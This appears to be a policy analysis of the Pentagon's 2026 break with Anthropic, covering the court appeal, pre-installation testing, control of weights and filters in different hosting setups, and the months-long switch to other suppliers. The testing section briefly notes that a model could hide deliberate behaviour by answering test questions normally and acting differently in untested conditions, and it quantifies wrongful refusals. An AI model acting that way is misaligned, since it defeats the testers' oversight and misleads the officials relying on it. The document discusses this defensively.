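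The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to hear the case again. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also think this one has a better chance than most, given the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. A new decision could change what the law allows the Pentagon to do about Anthropic, but is unlikely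 to affect the undisputed account of how a new model gets onto the network.

### What testing before use can catch

If the developer's influence enters with each new version, the main protection is testing before installation. These tests are good at finding common, obvious behaviour, such as a jump in refusals.

Testers can also quantify Katsas's worry. If a new version wrongly refuses 1 request in 2,000, an office that sends 10,000 requests a month will get about five wrongful refusals a month, perhaps one of them at a bad moment. A test of 500 ordinary questions has only a 22 per cent chance of producing even one, and testers would need about 6,000 questions to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

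Refusals are easier to find, though, when they concern particular subjects, as they tend to. If all the refusals concern blockades, and blockades come up in 1 request out of 100, the model is refusing 1 blockade question in 20. Sixty questions about blockades then give the testers the same 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one refusal. An office that knows which operations it is planning can write those 60 questions in a day or two. The Pentagon's method, as Lin describes it, fits this approach because its prompts imitate the intended work, though she does not say how many prompts the testers use.

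Testing is less likely to catch behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden, because a model can answer every test question normally and act differently only in conditions the testers did not think to reproduce.

A government that distrusts a developer should be slow to install its new versions. The version already in use has a record of months of real work, while the new one has only test results. This strengthens the case for running the two in parallel before switching.

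The department was moving away from fixed versions under Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models. Yet by the summer his lawyers were arguing that an update from a distrusted supplier could endanger soldiers. An official can hold both positions if he trusts every remaining supplier completely, but installing a new version from each of several companies every few months gives the department more chances to install a bad one.

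Keeping the approved version and declining the next one would have been much milder than excluding the company. The law the D.C. Circuit applied requires that no less drastic measure be reasonably available. Anthropic argued in its appeal brief that Hegseth had not properly considered narrower purchasing decisions or "operational controls", and a rule against installing new Claude versions without longer tests looks like one such control. The majority accepted the department's argument that no milder measure would be enough. Lin, applying a similar requirement, found boilerplate statements that no milder measure existed and no sign that anyone had considered one.

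In the Pentagon's defence, a frozen version of Claude would have been a stopgap, because the department would eventually have had to choose between an ageing model and an update from a company it did not trust. That is a good reason to look for another supplier, but a weaker reason to treat the installed copy as an immediate danger.

### An air-gapped copy and a model in somebody's cloud

Ramasamy's account holds for Claude on the Pentagon's systems, but not for every model a government uses. Who can change a model's answers depends on who runs the machines. The table shows the usual arrangement, which a contract can change.

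| Where the model runs | Who can replace the weights | Who can change filters and hidden instructions | Who can cut the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, and whoever built the application | The developer |
| A host's government cloud | The host, with a new version from the developer | The host and the contractor, and the developer if the contract gives it a role | The host |
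| An air-gapped network | Whoever runs the network, by bringing in a new file | Whoever runs the network | Whoever runs the network |

Michael's original fears are reasonable when the model runs on the developer's own service. A company can switch a model off for everybody, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and it can add a filter overnight. A ministry that uses this kind of service for crisis advice relies on the company's promises, the company's commercial interest in keeping customers, and whatever the ministry can learn by asking the model repeated questions.

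A government cloud puts another company between the developer and the official, but this protects the government only to the extent that the developer can no longer change the system. OpenAI says it can still update its filters, so it can affect what an official reads without training a new model. A department that runs tests only when new weights arrive would miss the change. A department worried about interference during an operation would do better to treat a new filter as a new version, so that nobody can switch it on until the testers have approved it.

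The customer also has to trust the host about which file is running. The host can check this with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. If the hash of the running weights matches the hash of the weights the testers approved, nobody has swapped them. An office that reaches the model through a cloud cannot compute the hash, so it has to rely on the host or pay somebody to inspect. A matching hash only proves that this is the file the testers saw, so it cannot show whether the developer slanted the model in training.

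The government has the most control over a model in an air-gapped network, but also the most work. Anthropic, for example, learns of a fault in Claude Gov only if an official reports it. The repair then goes through training, delivery, testing and approval like any other new version, and users have to work around the fault until it arrives.

Isolation makes the cause of a change easier to find. If the border analyst's list of options starts to look biased on an air-gapped network, either someone inside has changed something, such as the instructions, documents or weights, or the bias was always there and no earlier question had exposed it. The ministry can check both possibilities because it has the model file, the logs and the old test questions.

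## How hard was it to replace one supplier?

In early October 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. President Trump had ordered this a little over seven months earlier, and the department had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI the whole time. This is the best available test of whether a government with several contracts can change models, although some of the main claims about it come only from people with a stake in the answer.

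### From the ultimatum to the last removal

Before the break with Anthropic, officials expected Claude to be hard to replace. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published on 15 February, quotes one who conceded that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), published a day later, a senior official predicted that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain".

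On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday evening to allow the military unfettered use of Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the company was threatened with either exclusion as a supply-chain risk or an order under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February Trump told most agencies to stop using its technology at once. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that he gave the Pentagon six months because military platforms already relied on the technology.

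That weekend the United States attacked Iran. Two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in connection with the attack, according to Newsmax's *US Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Iran Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon did not say what Claude had done. A week later the military was still using it in the war.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the removal memo on 6 March. CBS News reported that the memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using them on defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), she would consider them for mission-critical work with no viable alternative.

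The deadline then slipped twice. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the March memo moved it from 27 August, six months after Trump's order, to 2 September. On 2 April, Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that everything on Palantir's systems, which include the Maven targeting platform, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The spokesperson's statement followed a few weeks later. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact.

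No independent source has confirmed when Claude left Maven. Toh and Mullins still listed Anthropic's models among Maven's tools on 26 October, and thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the two news reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March. Michael and Sankar were better placed to know, though both had reasons to make the change look easy. Claude had probably left Maven by October, but the claim that it left "months ago" is harder to check.

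Michael's wording in November was narrower than the spokesperson's. According to Freedom Bunker, when he was asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he ruled out "war activities" and supply-chain work. That leaves room for other uses. In May he had called Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding and patching software vulnerabilities, a separate matter that the whole government was handling. News outlets had reported in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was starting to use Mythos.

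### What made it slow

Much of the delay came from software that contractors had built around the model. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported on 4 March that Maven used prompts and workflows (series of automated steps, each using the output of the one before) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the platform.

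Programs written with Claude Code should keep running without it, but a prompt written for Claude may not work with another model. Suppose the border analyst's tool asks for four options with one risk under each, and the next step copies the risks into a table. Her contractor has adjusted the wording until Claude gets the layout right every time. Given the same prompt, a rival's model might put all the risks in a closing paragraph, leaving the table empty. Chishti and colleagues found that tasks with strict formats were among the least stable even between versions of Claude, so changing developers will probably break more of them.

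Anthropic also had people helping its customers. Michael acknowledged that it had become "deeply embedded" in the department while its rivals had been slower to supply engineers who work alongside a customer's staff (Ma 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

Outsiders expected security approval to take longest. In a Reuters report of 19 March, carried as Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took about seven months. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, but the department more likely put new models into systems it had already approved. Maven stayed in place while its model changed, and OpenAI's models had been approved for classified use on Microsoft's cloud since 2025.

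Users also had to relearn their work. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff went back to searching large data sets in Microsoft Excel, and developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through that data. One senior official sympathised with the frustrated developers but thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

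Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows on Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a rival and keeping the option to return. The seven months therefore include time people spent waiting to see whether they would have to switch, so they overstate how hard the technical work was. The switch might have finished sooner if the government had clearly made up its mind.

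### How well the replacements worked

Nobody has published test results that compare Claude with the models that replaced it on military work. In early March the Pentagon began asking 25 of its "power users" which rival models they preferred, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A poll that small can detect only a strong preference. If the users had no real preference between two models, 16 or more of the 25 would still pick the same one about 23 per cent of the time. At least 18 would have to agree for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

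In March, a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Both could be right, since OpenAI and xAI released new models in between. But Michael was probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, because the department had little reason to install new versions of a model it was removing.

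Sankar's claim of no operational impact is hard to reconcile with the staff who were using Excel in March, unless he meant that no military operation suffered. His company also sells the ability to switch models, and in the same interview he said this ability had driven its commercial growth.

Some complaints about the new tools are more about what users are allowed to do with them than about the models. One official told DefenseScoop, the outlet that published Vincent's report, that a job taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which does not let users build agents or connect the assistant to their inbox. A better model on the same site would not save much of that time.

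None of these accounts covers whether the advice changed, which is the analyst's main concern. Nearly all the models in the nuclear benchmark differed on escalation, so replacing Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI probably changed how often the department's tools suggest force. Nobody has published a measurement of this.

### Contracts held and substitutes ready

Michael took his fears about Claude to Hegseth after the January raid on Venezuela. Michael described a "whoa moment" when the leadership realised it depended on one company "without another alternative". By then the Pentagon had held agreements with three other developers for about six months or longer.

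In February 2026 the Pentagon had four contracts but no substitute for Claude that was already connected and tested for classified work. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that xAI had just agreed to put Grok on classified systems, but that sources doubted it could be an equivalent replacement for Claude. Google's and OpenAI's models were in use only on unclassified systems.

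Michael's later comments support this reading. In September he said it was a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He had spent months defending the break with Anthropic and had little to gain from admitting that the department had been unprepared for it, which makes the admission more credible.

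### Several models behind one platform

On 9 March, three days after Davies signed the removal memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told military leaders that Maven would become a programme of record, which brings stable long-term funding and would speed up its adoption across the services. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* puts the ceiling of the Maven contract at $1.3 billion. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems by September.

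The department was reducing its dependence on one developer while increasing its dependence on one integrator, the company that joins models, data and software into a single product. Sankar said that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people building AI applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). This gives the department a real choice of developer, but all of these models run through Palantir.

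Suppose a platform is unavailable on 1 per cent of days and each model on 2 per cent, with all failures independent. With one model, the analyst has no adviser on about 11 days a year. A second model on the same platform cuts that to 3.8 days, and a third cuts it only to 3.7, because nearly all the remaining days are the platform's own failures. If the second model ran on a separate platform with the same failure rate, she would have no adviser for about a third of a day a year.

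Outages are the easy case because the platform comes back. If Palantir raised its prices or fell out with a future administration, the department could still get the models from their developers, but not Maven's workflows or the software around them. Relying on a single cloud can also make it hard for a customer to leave. Toh and Mullins link to a report about a US Navy cloud system that could not be moved off Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt.

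There is also a good case for using an integrator. Palantir could change the model once for everyone who used Maven, while each office that had built its own tools had to do the work itself. If Michael is right that the Palantir work switched models months before the rest, relying on an integrator made it faster to leave the developer.

### Seven months as a success

A defender of the Pentagon could say that having several contracts worked as intended. During a war, the department removed the only AI model on its classified systems, and no operation is publicly known to have failed as a result. It could do this because it was already dealing with the other developers. OpenAI announced its classified deal on the day of Trump's order, and the Pentagon was testing rival models within about a week. A government that had dealt only with Anthropic would have had to find, vet and negotiate with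 new suppliers first.

I find this mostly persuasive, but I'm unsure how much the 2025 contracts contributed. They paid for prototypes, and the developers had to agree on new terms for classified work in 2026. The Pentagon's size probably mattered at least as much, since few companies would make it wait. A smaller ministry with the same four contracts might have needed longer to replace a supplier.

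Claude also kept working throughout, which the Pentagon could not count on next time. Anthropic offered to help with the handover, and the Pentagon set its own deadline and could extend it. The table shows how long an office would be without a model in other circumstances. Its last column uses the 214 days from Trump's order to the final deadline.

| How the office loses its model | Warning | Days without a model if a switch takes 1 day | If it takes 30 days | If it takes 214 days |
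|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to the Pentagon | 181 days | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Retirement on Azure Government | 60 days | 0 | 0 | 154 |
| Shortest retirement notice on Amazon Bedrock | 45 days | 0 | 0 | 169 |
| Export controls of June 2026 | None | 1 | 18, when the controls ended | 18, when the controls ended |

The 33 days in the first row are how far the department overran its original deadline, which it handled by moving the date. The rows on retirement overstate the usual difficulty, because an office can often move to the same developer's next model, which needs less rebuilding. If an office loses a supplier suddenly, even a 30-day switch is too slow to help.

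### Measuring readiness

Three measures would show a minister whether an office has a usable substitute or just a second contract: the number of days a switch would take, the share of tasks tested on the second model, and the result of the last rehearsal.

The count of days should run from the decision to switch until the last important task works on the new model, because the last tenth could be the hardest. Vincent does not report whether Michael's "about 90%" referred to systems, users or requests. It also helps to break the total into steps. If security approval takes 60 days, rebuilding prompts 20 and training staff five, an unprepared office needs 85 days, while one that had the second model approved in advance needs 25.

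The share of tasks tested should come with a separate figure for critical tasks. Suppose an office has 40 kinds of task, and its second model has passed the acceptance test on 30 of them, or 75 per cent. If those 30 include only three of its eight critical tasks, the figure that matters in a crisis is 38 per cent. Both figures go out of date when either developer releases a new version, unless the office has pinned the version it tested.

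In a rehearsal, the office turns off its main model for a day, perhaps once a quarter, and does its real work on the second. Staff record which tasks stopped, how long each took to restore and how the advice changed. The analyst might find that her tool works but that reinforcement now comes first in twice as many of the invented crises. It is better to learn this before a real crisis. An office that works through an integrator should sometimes rehearse without the integrator's platform too, because the second model might be reachable only through that platform.

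These preparations cost money every year for a switch that may never happen. Suppose keeping the second model ready takes 300 hours of staff time a year, and an unprepared switch would lose each of 20 analysts an hour a day for about 150 working days, or 3,000 hours in total. Counting staff time alone, preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a forced switch is more than one in ten a year. Agencies faced two sudden losses of access to Anthropic's models in the first half of 2026, by Trump's order and by export controls, but one unusual year is a poor guide to the long-run rate. An office that drafts routine letters could reasonably skip the rehearsals. For crisis advice, the staff time is small compared with the harm of having no adviser, or an untested one, on the day the brigades move.
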